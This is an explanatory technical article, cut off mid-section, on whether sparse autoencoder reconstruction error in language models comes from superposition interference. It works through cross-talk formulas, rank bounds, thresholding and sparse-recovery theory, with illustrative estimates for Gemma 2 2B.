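# Whether sparse autoencoder reconstruction error behaves like superposition interference noise

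## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activations of a larger network from a short list of learned directions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, use SAEs to split those activations into parts that people can name. The rebuilt activation never matches the original exactly. The difference between them is called the reconstruction error, and what it consists of is still an open question.

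Some of the reconstruction error may come from interference. When a network represents more properties of its input than its activations have dimensions, the representations must overlap, which is called superposition. The presence of one property then disturbs the reading of another. If this interference contributes to the error, the error should grow with the number of properties present at once and have a recognisable structure. Researchers can check both, at least indirectly.

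### Features as directions

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of d numbers, which every layer updates. The vector at a given layer is called the activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) measured SAE errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with d below 5,000. Most work of this kind looks at the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output and that all later layers take as input.

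Individual entries of the vector are often hard to interpret, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis is an attempt to explain why. Earlier researchers had floated the idea, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, gave it the form that later work took up and showed it happening in small networks. They model a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is in French", as a direction in activation space. An activation is then a weighted sum:

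x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i (of length one, for simplicity) and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. There are n features, and s of them have non-zero strength on a given input. The activation has to be linear in the strengths, but the strengths can depend on the text in any way.

Real activations may not fit this formula exactly. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add a term ξ for noise and any structure that the sum leaves out. This term matters because anything in ξ would also end up in an SAE's error, even though it isn't interference.

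### Superposition and its price

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with d. A network in superposition uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions (n > d).

Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition of superposition, which requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. The overlap requirement rules out a common false positive. Rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees can make every neuron respond to several features, but the directions stay perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. A neuron that responds to several features is therefore weak evidence of superposition, and the hypothesis needs other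 support.

The price of overlap shows up when something reads a feature. The natural way to read feature i is to take the dot product of the activation with its direction, which gives

wᵢ·x = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over every j other than i.

The first term is the true strength. The sum is the interference, or cross-talk, to which each other active feature contributes in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with wᵢ. Finding how quickly that sum grows with s requires a separate statistical derivation. In this model the activation itself is an exact sum of features, and interference appears only when a feature's strength is read from it. Interference can therefore cause reconstruction error only through the method used to read the features.

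Superposition causes little error when features are sparse enough. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension with opposite signs, so the activation is f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently on (strength 1) with probability p and otherwise off. A positive activation means the first feature is on, a negative one means the second is, and the scheme fails only when both are on and cancel. This happens with probability p² and makes both features wrong, so the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and discarding the other gives an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.01 the shared dimension's error is 50 times smaller, and at p = 0.5 the two errors are equal.

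This works only if the decoder is nonlinear, usually a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The best linear decoder for the same two features explains only half of each one's variance, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn such arrangements on their own. They trained small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. With 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions, a network trained on features that were nearly always active kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarer, the network stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs and then in more complex shapes. Networks without the ReLU never did this at any level of sparsity. Sparsity matters because it changes which inputs dominate the training loss. When features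 are rare, most inputs contain at most one active feature, and with one active feature any negative interference adds nothing to the loss because the ReLU removes it. When several features are active, the interference compounds and distorts the readings of the active features too.

### Three features in two dimensions

One of the shapes in those experiments is a triangle, which is simple enough to work out by hand. Three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so the dot product of any two is −½, and feature strengths are zero or positive. The decoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and applies a ReLU.

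If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU turns the two negative readings into zeros, so the result is exactly right for any t. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

Now suppose the first two features are both active at strength t. Each has a readout of t − t/2 = t/2, and the third has a readout of −t, which the ReLU sets to zero. The decoder identifies the right features but halves their strengths. A decoder that used the constraint that at most two features are ever active could correct this, because only one combination of strengths would then fit the activation.

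When all three features are active at strength t, their directions sum to zero, so the activation is zero, just as it is when no feature is active. No decoder can tell these two patterns apart. Better decoding can fix the first failure, which comes from a weak decoder, but not this one, because the activation has lost the information.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a toy model the experimenter knows the feature directions. In a trained language model nobody does, and an SAE is an attempt to estimate them from a large sample of activations. It has two halves. The encoder computes a strength for each of m learned directions, and the decoder adds those directions up again:

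z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation and x̂ (read "x-hat") is its reconstruction. E and D are matrices that the SAE learns, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a step that sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of D is a direction, and each entry of z is the strength of one latent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind release of several hundred SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" for what an SAE learns and "feature" for what the network is supposed to represent. The distinction matters because a latent may match a feature, a fragment of one, or a blend of several. The dictionary size m is usually much larger than d, and in Gemma Scope it ranges from about 16,000 to about a million.

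Most of the SAEs in the evidence on reconstruction error use one of two versions of σ. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), a report from OpenAI, uses TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The trainer picks k, and training minimises only the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and a helper term that revives latents that have stopped firing.

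*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the alternative, JumpReLU, for SAEs. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ. Values above θ pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ for each active latent, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for a threshold by considering an encoder reading that is high when a feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets the small positive values through as false positives. Lowering the offset b removes them, but it also shrinks every genuine strength by the same amount. A threshold removes them without changing the genuine strengths. They don't say where the small positive values come from, but interference from overlapping features would be expected to produce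 such values.

### Measuring what is left over

The reconstruction error is the vector x − x̂. The usual summary of its size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the mean squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average over the dataset. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1.

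Reconstruction error is measured in activation space, so it is a poor gauge of whether an SAE has recovered the right features. An SAE that uses the triangle's three true directions for both encoder and decoder, with a plain ReLU and no offsets, reconstructs the activation perfectly when one feature is active. With two equally active, it returns exactly half of the activation. With all three equally active, the activation and the reconstruction are both zero, so there is no error even though the SAE detects none of the features. Larger synthetic tests show the same gap between reconstruction and recovery. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and co-workers with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, in which SAEs of matching size explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the directions with reasonable accuracy.

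FVU also doesn't measure whether the missing part matters to the model. To test this, researchers splice the reconstruction into the language model in place of one layer's original activation, run the remaining layers, and measure the rise in cross-entropy loss, the next-token prediction error that language models are trained to minimise. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable across the places in a layer where they trained SAEs, but splicing into the residual stream consistently raised the loss more. They conjecture that this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas any one sublayer contributes only a small part of it.

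Even a very large SAE leaves an error that worsens the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more forgiving scale, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues distrust that scale because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

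### Active features and active latents

The last standard measure is L0, the average number of latents with non-zero strength per token. L0 is not a reliable estimate of s, the number of features actually active, and treating it as one would cause much of the confusion about interference in SAEs.

| Quantity | Meaning | Who or what fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| d | dimension of the activation | the model's design |
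| n | number of true features | the trained model; unknown |
| m | number of latents | the SAE's trainer |
| s | true features active on one input | the model and the input; unobserved |
| L0 | average number of latents active | the SAE's training |

The trainer controls L0. For *Gemma Scope 2*, the follow-up release for the Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the same layers with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. Gemma 3 processes a given sentence the same way whichever SAE a researcher later applies to it, so s is the same for all three, and at most one of the targets could equal the average s. TopK SAEs are stricter still, using k latents on every token regardless of the token.

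Interference should increase with s, the number of features in the activation. Reconstruction error falls as L0 rises, as Gao and colleagues found when they varied k, because an SAE that uses more latents can copy the activation more closely. A plot of error against L0 therefore shows the effect of letting the SAE use more latents. It doesn't show how error changes with s, so a falling curve is not evidence against interference.

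### What is at stake in the question

The error that SAEs leave may be the noise that superposition implies, or it may be something else. Some of it may remain however large the dictionary gets. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs as the number of latents increased, and the fit was much better with a constant that no number of latents removes. At k = 32, their formula puts this floor at about a fifth of the variance. That is an extrapolation far beyond any SAE that exists, but it worried people. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, and they suggested that the activations might contain some unstructured noise. Engels and colleagues call the part that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter" and studied it in its own right.

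The remedy depends on the cause. If the error consists mostly of features the dictionary hasn't learned, more latents and more training data should reduce it. If the dictionary has the right directions but interference between them makes the encoder misestimate the features, extra latents won't help much and a better encoder is needed. Theoretical work by Shi and colleagues suggests that improvement is possible. They find that a fixed linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of active features, while a decoder that solves a new optimisation problem for each input needs only roughly linear growth. If activations are not sparse sums of directions, neither change will help much, and researchers need a different model of activations.

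The question also bears on the superposition hypothesis, which explains why neurons are hard to interpret. Other accounts explain this too, and a hypothesis that fits any result isn't worth much. The hypothesis makes its numerical predictions about interference. McDougall and colleagues still listed how much SAEs miss and how models cope with interference between features as separate open problems. To tell whether they are the same problem, we first need to know what interference noise should look like.

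## What interference noise should look like

Reading feature i with a dot product adds cross-talk to its true strength:

Iᵢ = Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over the other active features.

The size of interference noise depends on the feature directions, which nobody knows for a trained language model. The usual starting assumption is that each direction is random and independent of the other directions and of which features are active.

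### The size of the cross-talk

If we choose the axes so that wᵢ lies along the first one, its dot product with another direction wⱼ is the first coordinate of wⱼ. The squares of wⱼ's d coordinates add up to one, and for a random direction every coordinate has the same distribution, so the average square of each is 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the overlap between two random directions has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d.

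Each overlap enters the cross-talk multiplied by a strength fⱼ. The overlaps are independent, so their variances add:

variance of Iᵢ = (1/d) Σ fⱼ² = ((s − 1)/d) × (mean squared strength)

This is for a feature that is itself active. For an inactive feature all s active features contribute, and s replaces s − 1.

The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has d = 2,304, so two random directions there typically overlap by about 1/48, or 0.02. If every active feature has strength 1, the standard deviation of the cross-talk is 0.16 with s = 60 active features and 0.42 with s = 400. An active feature therefore gives a reading of 1 ± 0.16 at s = 60, which is easy to tell from zero, and 1 ± 0.42 at s = 400, which is often not easy to tell from zero.

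The tails matter more than the typical value, because almost all features are inactive on any one input and each could cause a false alarm. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that when no strength exceeds 1, the probability of cross-talk of size t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/2s), which has the form of a Gaussian tail. In simulations with up to 24 active features and 512 dimensions, a Gaussian approximation closely matched the observed failure rates wherever failures were rare.

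Suppose Gemma's 2,304 dimensions hold 16,384 features, 60 of them active at strength 1, and we count a feature as present if its reading exceeds 0.5. Under the Gaussian, about 16 inactive features would be wrongly counted as present. With a million features, nearly a thousand would be, far more than the 60 that are active. If 400 of the original 16,384 features were active, about 1,800 inactive ones would be counted.

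The variance also grows with the square of each feature's strength, so one feature of strength 10 adds as much as a hundred features of strength 1. When the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, Σ fⱼ² is about the squared length of the activation, so the cross-talk on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about ‖x‖/√d, whatever s is. This complicates any test of whether error grows with s, because inputs with more active features may also have stronger or weaker ones.

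### Could training do better than random directions?

A trained network might arrange its features to overlap less than random directions do. On average it can't do much better. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the relevant lower bound, which follows from a classical argument about matrix rank. Write Mᵢⱼ for the response of the readout for feature i to one unit of feature j, and scale each readout so that Mᵢᵢ = 1. The matrix M passes through a d-dimensional activation, so its rank is at most d, while its diagonal sums to n. For any matrix of rank d, the squared diagonal sum is at most d times the sum of all squared entries. The squared entries therefore add up to at least n²/d. Taking away the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives

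average squared cross-talk ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1))

The floor is zero when n = d, because the features can then all be perpendicular. For three features in two dimensions the floor is 1/4, and the triangle attains it exactly because each pair overlaps by −½, which squares to 1/4. When n is much larger than d, the floor is close to 1/d, which random directions also give. Borobia and colleagues generated random directions in seven shapes matching real dictionaries, and their cross-talk under the best linear readout was within 0.05% of the floor.

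They also measured 40 released weight matrices, 24 from SAE decoders and 16 from the layers of a language model. All 40 had more cross-talk than random directions of the same shape, at 0.6% to 20% above the floor. A 20% increase in variance raises the standard deviation by only about 10%, so the estimates of 0.16 and 0.42 would barely change. SAEs trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of one model stayed within 0.7% of the floor, so the excess seems to come from what the model learned rather than from SAE training itself.

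These are measurements of latents, which may not match the model's features. More seriously, the average weights all pairs of features equally, including pairs that never occur together. A network can let features such as "this text is in French" and "this text is in Japanese" overlap heavily with little harm. It can also let features that often occur together overlap heavily. The floor therefore gives the minimum total overlap, but not how much of that overlap affects real inputs.

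### Interference is in the reading, not in the activation

This noise is only in the readings, not in the activation itself. If we know which 60 features are active in Gemma, we can find their strengths by solving 2,304 equations in 60 unknowns. When the 60 directions are linearly independent, there is exactly one solution and the reconstruction error is zero, even if many of the directions overlap.

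The hard part is finding the active set, and no decoder can do it if a second set of s features could give the same activation. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses a condition that rules this out. For some constant γ above zero, every combination v of at most 2s feature directions must produce an activation of length at least γ‖v‖. If two codes with s active features each gave the same activation, their difference would involve at most 2s directions and produce an activation of length zero, so the condition would force the difference itself to be zero. Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability once d is large enough, and for a fixed s the required d grows only with the logarithm of n. The triangle violates it because its three directions add up to zero.

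Readings full of interference can still reconstruct an activation perfectly. Suppose the directions are spread evenly enough to attain the floor with their own dot products as readouts. Then multiplying each of the n readings by its direction and adding the results gives exactly (n/d)·x, and dividing by n/d returns the activation x. Every reading may be wrong, but the errors cancel in the sum. They stop cancelling when a decoder keeps only a few readings, as a sparse autoencoder must.

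If a sparse decoder had the right dictionary and always found the right features and strengths, it would have no reconstruction error, so any interference error in an SAE comes from its encoder.

### Reading features with a fixed linear map

The simplest decoder uses one fixed readout direction for each feature, which need not equal the feature direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with two overlapping features, "cat" and "happy". A readout for "cat" that is perpendicular to the "happy" direction recovers "cat" perfectly. This works for up to d linearly independent features, but once n exceeds d, the floor applies and some cross-talk is unavoidable.

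The number of dimensions a linear readout needs depends on how accurate it must be and for which sets of features. Garg and colleagues require every reading to be within ε of the truth for every possible set of s features. The worst sets are those whose overlaps all have the same sign. In Gemma, 59 overlaps of 1/48 with the same sign would add up to 1.2, which is larger than the feature itself, whereas random signs give 0.16. To keep the error within ε even for the worst sets, each overlap must be below about ε/s, and fitting n directions with overlaps that small takes a number of dimensions proportional to s² log n. Garg and colleagues prove that no linear readout can meet this requirement with far fewer dimensions, which is the source of the nearly quadratic requirement that Shi and colleagues report.

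Vompa asks for less, namely that the readings are accurate for a typical set. With no other noise, all cross-talk stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2s/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

The requirement is now proportional to s, because overlaps of random sign mostly cancel. For d = 2,304, ε = 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula allows 21 active features when n is 16,384 and 16 when n is about a million. This is a sufficient condition, so the true limits are somewhat higher. Interference depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many the model has.

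The two results are compatible because one covers every set and the other covers nearly every set. Reconstruction error is normally averaged over a large sample of text, so the typical case is the better guide unless ordinary text tends to activate features whose overlaps share a sign.

### Adding a threshold

A threshold turns noisy readings into a decision about which features are present. If every active strength is 1 and the cutoff is 0.5, the decision is correct for every feature as long as all cross-talk stays below 0.5. Borobia and colleagues show that with n = d² random directions, thresholding recovers the exact active set with high probability for s up to a constant times d/log d, even though every linear readout has an average squared error of at least order s/d under the same conditions.

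This only helps for typical sets. Garg and colleagues find that when every set must work, adding an offset and an activation function to a linear readout doesn't significantly increase the number of features a layer can hold.

A threshold also doesn't correct the readings that pass it, so an active feature that reads 1.16 enters the reconstruction at 1.16. The standard SAE encoder works this way, although training can adjust its readout directions and offsets to reduce the resulting error. Even when such an encoder picks the right latents, interference can leave an error made up of small amounts of the active directions.

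Uneven strengths are a bigger problem. Suppose 59 features in Gemma have strength 1 and a sixtieth has strength 0.2. The cross-talk on the weak feature has a standard deviation of 0.16, nearly as large as its strength. Among 16,384 features, about 1,700 inactive ones would have readings above 0.2, so no cutoff can keep the weak feature and exclude all of them.

### Solving for the sparse code

A sparse-optimisation decoder looks for a small set of features that together explain the whole activation, instead of judging each feature separately. One such decoder, basis pursuit, picks the strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce the activation exactly. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Its classical results guarantee that basis pursuit finds the true strengths, whichever s features are active, when d is at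 least of the order of s log(n/s) and the feature directions are suitable, as random directions usually are.

Orthogonal matching pursuit finds the active features one at a time. At each step it picks the feature with the strongest reading, fits the strengths of all the features picked so far, subtracts their contribution and takes new readings from the remainder. In the example above, once it has found and subtracted the 59 strong features, only 0.2 times the weak feature's direction is left. Subtracting the strong features also removes their interference, so the weak feature now has a reading of 0.2, while a typical inactive feature has a reading of about 0.004.

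The gain is smaller for typical sets, where thresholding already does well, because the contrast between quadratic and linear growth compares guarantees for every possible set. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal, 2008) studies random measurements with added noise and proves that any algorithm needs on the order of s log(n − s) measurements. Picking the features with the largest correlations achieves the same order, so the differences lie in the constants. *Ranked Sparse Signal Support Detection* (2011) compares thresholding with orthogonal matching pursuit and with the lasso, a relative of basis pursuit that tolerates noise. Both can need as few as a quarter of the measurements that thresholding needs. Unlike thresholding, they also don't need more when the weakest active feature is much weaker than the average one. That second advantage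 probably matters more for language models, where feature strengths appear to vary widely.

Wainwright showed in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* that the lasso's probability of finding the right set goes to one when the number of measurements is above a certain threshold and to zero when it is below another. So for a broad class of random measurements, a good decoder's mistakes should be rare up to some value of s and become common fairly abruptly beyond it. A thresholding encoder should instead get worse gradually, because the strengths it keeps become less accurate with every extra active feature.

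Vompa tried better decoding on real activations by training SAEs with three kinds of encoder, each limited to 32 active latents: ordinary single-pass TopK, a method that starts from TopK and refines the latents' strengths over several rounds, and matching pursuit. In CLIP, a model that relates images to text, TopK left 30% of the variance unexplained, while the other two each left 24%. That is about a fifth less, so interference in the encoder could be a real but minor part of the error.

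The language-model result is harder to interpret. In Qwen3-4B, all the encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance, possibly because of a few extremely large activations, so this measure barely distinguishes them. Splicing the reconstruction into the model raised the loss by 0.04 with matching pursuit, 0.10 with TopK, and 0.13 with the refinement method after 16 rounds. Each encoder was also trained together with its own dictionary, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of better inference. Isolating it requires holding the dictionary fixed and changing only how the strengths are computed.

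### When overlap helps

The variance formula assumes that a feature's overlaps with other features are unrelated to which features occur together. This assumption fails for real text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that networks can arrange correlated features so that cross-talk adds to the signal.

The smallest example has two features that are always on together at the same strength t. Give both the same direction in a single dimension, with length 1/√2 instead of one. The activation is √2·t, and the reading of each feature is t, which is exactly right. Half of that reading comes from the feature itself and half is cross-talk from its partner. More generally, Prieto and colleagues consider a linear network that compresses features and then reconstructs them. If the feature strengths vary in no more independent ways than the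 activation has dimensions, the best such network has no error, and the cross-talk on feature i is

Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

The interference is proportional to the feature's own strength, so it behaves as signal. But if an unusual input turns on only one of the two partners, at strength t, both get a reading of t/2. The active feature then reads at half its true strength, and the inactive one falsely appears to be on.

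Prieto and colleagues tested whether nonlinear networks use this trick by training small autoencoders with a ReLU on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, so the researchers knew the true features, and these had realistic correlations. The network placed "Christmas" near the winter months, so "December" raised the reading of "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

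The word "Beatles" gave the clearest evidence. The network could hardly reconstruct it when it was the only word in the input. In real passages the network explained more than half of its variance, and in 81% of the passages containing the word, context made the reconstruction better than for the word alone. The ReLU and a negative offset suppressed most false alarms in passages that mentioned related words but not "Beatles". Interference could therefore be both helpful and harmful, even for one word.

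The amount of helpful interference varies between networks. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words well, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. Tight compression and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favoured the helpful arrangement. Language models are usually trained with weight decay, but they are not trained to reconstruct lists of words, and Prieto and colleagues did not fit SAEs to these networks. Their result shows what superposition can look like on correlated data, but it does not establish how much of it Gemma or Llama contains.

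If feature directions are random, cross-talk averages to zero and its variance grows in proportion to s. If features that occur together overlap positively, the cross-talk has a predictable average and can grow faster with s. Two inputs with the same s can also have very different errors, depending on whether their active features often occur together. Finding no simple relation between error and s therefore rules out random interference, but not all interference.

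### Telling interference from its rivals

Three other sources could produce the same reconstruction error. The first is that the dictionary may lack some features. Peng and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a good dictionary that is too small contains the most common features and omits the rarer ones, rather than containing blends of features. They tested this on two text embedding models. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Even an ideal decoder would leave the omitted features in the error.

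The activation may also contain a dense component, which is present on nearly every input and isn't a sum of a few features. Engels and colleagues suspect from their error measurements that SAEs largely fail to learn some entire subspaces. Finally, the dictionary may be wrong, with latents that point in slightly wrong directions or merge several features. These sources can also interact. A dense component adds noise to every reading, so it takes less interference to make the encoder pick the wrong latents.

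Four measurements could separate these causes. The first is how the error grows with s, best measured as a share of the activation's squared length. If an encoder picks the right latents but leaves cross-talk in their strengths, each of the s strengths has a squared error proportional to s, so the total squared error grows as s². The activation's squared length grows only as s, so the share lost grows in proportion to s. Missing features also add error as s rises, but if they are always the same fraction of the active features, the share lost to them stays constant.

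When the encoder misjudges the strengths of the latents that fired, it leaves an error along those latents. Active features that it missed leave an error along other directions in the dictionary. Sixty active latents span at most 60 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so an error in a random direction would have only about 2.6% of its squared length in their span. A much larger share would point towards interference, although ordinary shrinkage of the strengths would produce it too. The measurement has to use the encoder's own strengths, because refitting them by least squares makes the remaining error perpendicular to every latent used, whatever caused the error.

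The most direct test is to improve inference while keeping the dictionary fixed, since this removes the supposed cause of the error. If s is above the limit for sparse recovery, better inference can fail to remove interference error, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

Finally, interference error depends only on which features are active and how strongly, so anyone who knew both could calculate it. In practice, researchers know only which latents fired, so a feature that the encoder missed because of interference would look like new information in the error.

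| Test | Interference | Unlearned features | Dense component | Wrong dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of error as s grows, dictionary fixed | Rises roughly in proportion to s, faster once the encoder picks wrong latents | Roughly constant, if a constant fraction of active features is missing | Falls, if the component's size doesn't depend on s | Roughly constant |
| Direction of the error | Along latents that fired, rightly or falsely, and features the encoder missed | Along directions absent from the dictionary | In much the same subspace on every input, whichever latents fire | Along the gap between true and learned directions, repeated whenever the feature is active |
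| Better inference, same dictionary | Error largely disappears if s is below the recovery limit | Error mostly remains | Error mostly remains | Error mostly remains, though other latents may patch some of it |
| Information beyond the true active features | None | None, but the error reveals features for which the dictionary has no latent | Some, unless the component is pure noise | None, but the error may separate features that one latent merges |

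## How an encoder turns interference into reconstruction error

If an SAE's dictionary has the right directions, only the strengths that the encoder sends to the decoder can still be wrong. Suppose the directions are right for an activation in Gemma 2 2B with 60 active features, and the SAE has one latent for every feature the model can represent. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each latent's direction, keeps values above 0.5 and sets the rest to zero. Cross-talk can make the resulting strengths wrong in three ways.

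Say the feature "this text is in French" is active at strength 1 and receives 0.16 of cross-talk. It reads 1.16, passes the cutoff and enters the reconstruction 16% too strong. The feature "legal document" is absent, but its overlaps with the 60 active features happen to add up to 0.54. It passes too, so the decoder adds a direction that the activation doesn't contain. "Sarcasm" is present at strength 0.6 and receives −0.15 of cross-talk. It reads 0.45, and the encoder drops it. The reconstruction error is the sum of such mistakes:

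x − x̂ = −0.16 w(French) − 0.54 w(legal) + 0.6 w(sarcasm) + …

Every term lies along a direction in the dictionary. Engels and colleagues call this kind of error "introduced", because the SAE adds it while handling features it has already learned. A TopK encoder always keeps k latents, so a false latent with a high reading makes it miss a true one with a lower reading.

### How large the mistakes are

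The random-direction model gives rough sizes for these mistakes, assuming active strengths of exactly 1. The figures here are back-of-envelope estimates, not measurements of Gemma.

Suppose first that the encoder picks exactly the right latents and misjudges only their strengths. Each strength is off by its cross-talk, which has a variance of about s/d. The s errors point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the total squared error is about s × s/d, while the activation's squared length is about s. The share lost is therefore close to s/d. Allowing for the small overlaps between the errors adds a second term:

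relative squared error ≈ s/d + (s/d)²

This error is 2.7% for 60 active features and 20% for 400. Fitting the strengths of the same latents by least squares would give zero error in both cases, so all of the error comes from estimating each latent's strength separately.

Some of the loss is easy to recover by scaling down the projected strengths, which make the reconstruction too long because overlapping latents count part of the activation twice. Multiplying every strength by 0.95 at s = 60 lowers the error to 2.4%, and multiplying by 0.76 at s = 400 lowers it to 11%. A trained encoder can learn such a factor. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. Some shrinkage is the best response to cross-talk that the encoder can't remove, although researchers usually treat it as a flaw.

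| Gemma 2 2B, d = 2,304, 16,384 latents | s = 60 | s = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Error with the right latents, strengths by projection | 2.7% | 20% |
| The same, with one common scaling factor | 2.4% | 11% |
| The same latents, strengths by least squares | 0 | 0 |
| False latents at a cutoff of 0.5 | about 16 | about 1,800 |
| Missed latents at a cutoff of 0.5 | about 0.05 | about 46 |

Choosing the wrong latents adds more error than misestimating the strengths of the right ones. At s = 60, the 16 false latents raise the total error from 2.7% to about 12%. A cutoff of 0.65 reduces the total error to about 4%, with about half a false latent let through and just under one true latent missed per activation.

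At s = 400 no cutoff works well. With a cutoff of 0.5, the false latents' own contributions add up to 2.4 times the activation's squared length, so outputting nothing would leave a smaller error. A cutoff of 1 still lets through about 130 false latents and loses half of the true ones. So interference should leave a small error that training can mostly contain if s is in the tens, but it could account for all the error that SAEs leave if s is in the hundreds.

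### Why a single pass can't be exact

Training can give the encoder readout directions that differ from the latents' own directions, but no choice of directions removes the problem entirely. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves this for encoders that apply one matrix followed by a ReLU.

Such an encoder, with no offset, cannot give the right strengths for every set of up to s features when s is at least 2. If it could, then with one feature active, that feature's reading would equal its strength, and every other reading would be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes it. Readings add, so when a second feature is also active, the first feature's reading is its strength plus the cross-talk from the second. This is correct only if the cross-talk is exactly zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so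 there could be no cross-talk anywhere. The n features would then produce n independent patterns of readings, which is impossible because the readings pass through an activation with only d dimensions, and d is less than n.

O'Neill and colleagues call the shortfall the amortisation gap. It is the difference between the code that a shared encoder computes in one pass and the best sparse code that an unrestricted search could find for the same input. The term comes from statistics, where "amortised" inference uses one learned function instead of a separate optimisation for each observation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines SAEs in these terms. The gap closes only if the encoder is expressive and well trained enough to return the optimal code for every activation.

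The proof concerns the worst case, ruling out an encoder that is exact for every possible set of features. O'Neill and colleagues note that it doesn't conflict with older results in which similar encoders recover most random codes approximately, or with high probability. The theorem therefore establishes that the gap exists, but not how large it is in a language model.

### What a trained encoder does about cross-talk

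Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derived an equation that shows where the cross-talk can go. Write Eᵢ for the encoder's readout direction for latent i, Dⱼ for the decoder direction of latent j, and r for the reconstruction error. An active latent has strength zᵢ = Eᵢ·x + bᵢ. Replacing x with the reconstruction plus r, and leaving out the decoder's offset, gives

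0 = (Eᵢ·Dᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ (Eᵢ·Dⱼ)zⱼ + bᵢ + Eᵢ·r, summed over the other active latents j

Costa and Tolooshams call this the encoder consistency identity. It holds for every active latent, however well the SAE is trained. The sum is the incoming cross-talk, and the other three terms have to balance it. The encoder can respond to the latent's own direction with a factor other than one, or its offset bᵢ can cancel a fixed amount. Any remaining cross-talk must appear in the residual coupling Eᵢ·r, which is the encoder's response to the part of the input that the reconstruction missed.

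In the simplest SAE, each latent's readout direction equals its decoder direction and has length one, and there is no offset. The first and third terms are then zero, so Dᵢ·r equals minus the incoming cross-talk. If a latent receives 0.16 of cross-talk, the reconstruction error has a component of −0.16 along that latent. If the strengths were a least-squares fit, r would be perpendicular to every active latent, which in this SAE is possible only if the cross-talk is zero.

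Costa and Tolooshams describe four ways in which an SAE can accommodate cross-talk, depending on what its encoder is free to adjust:

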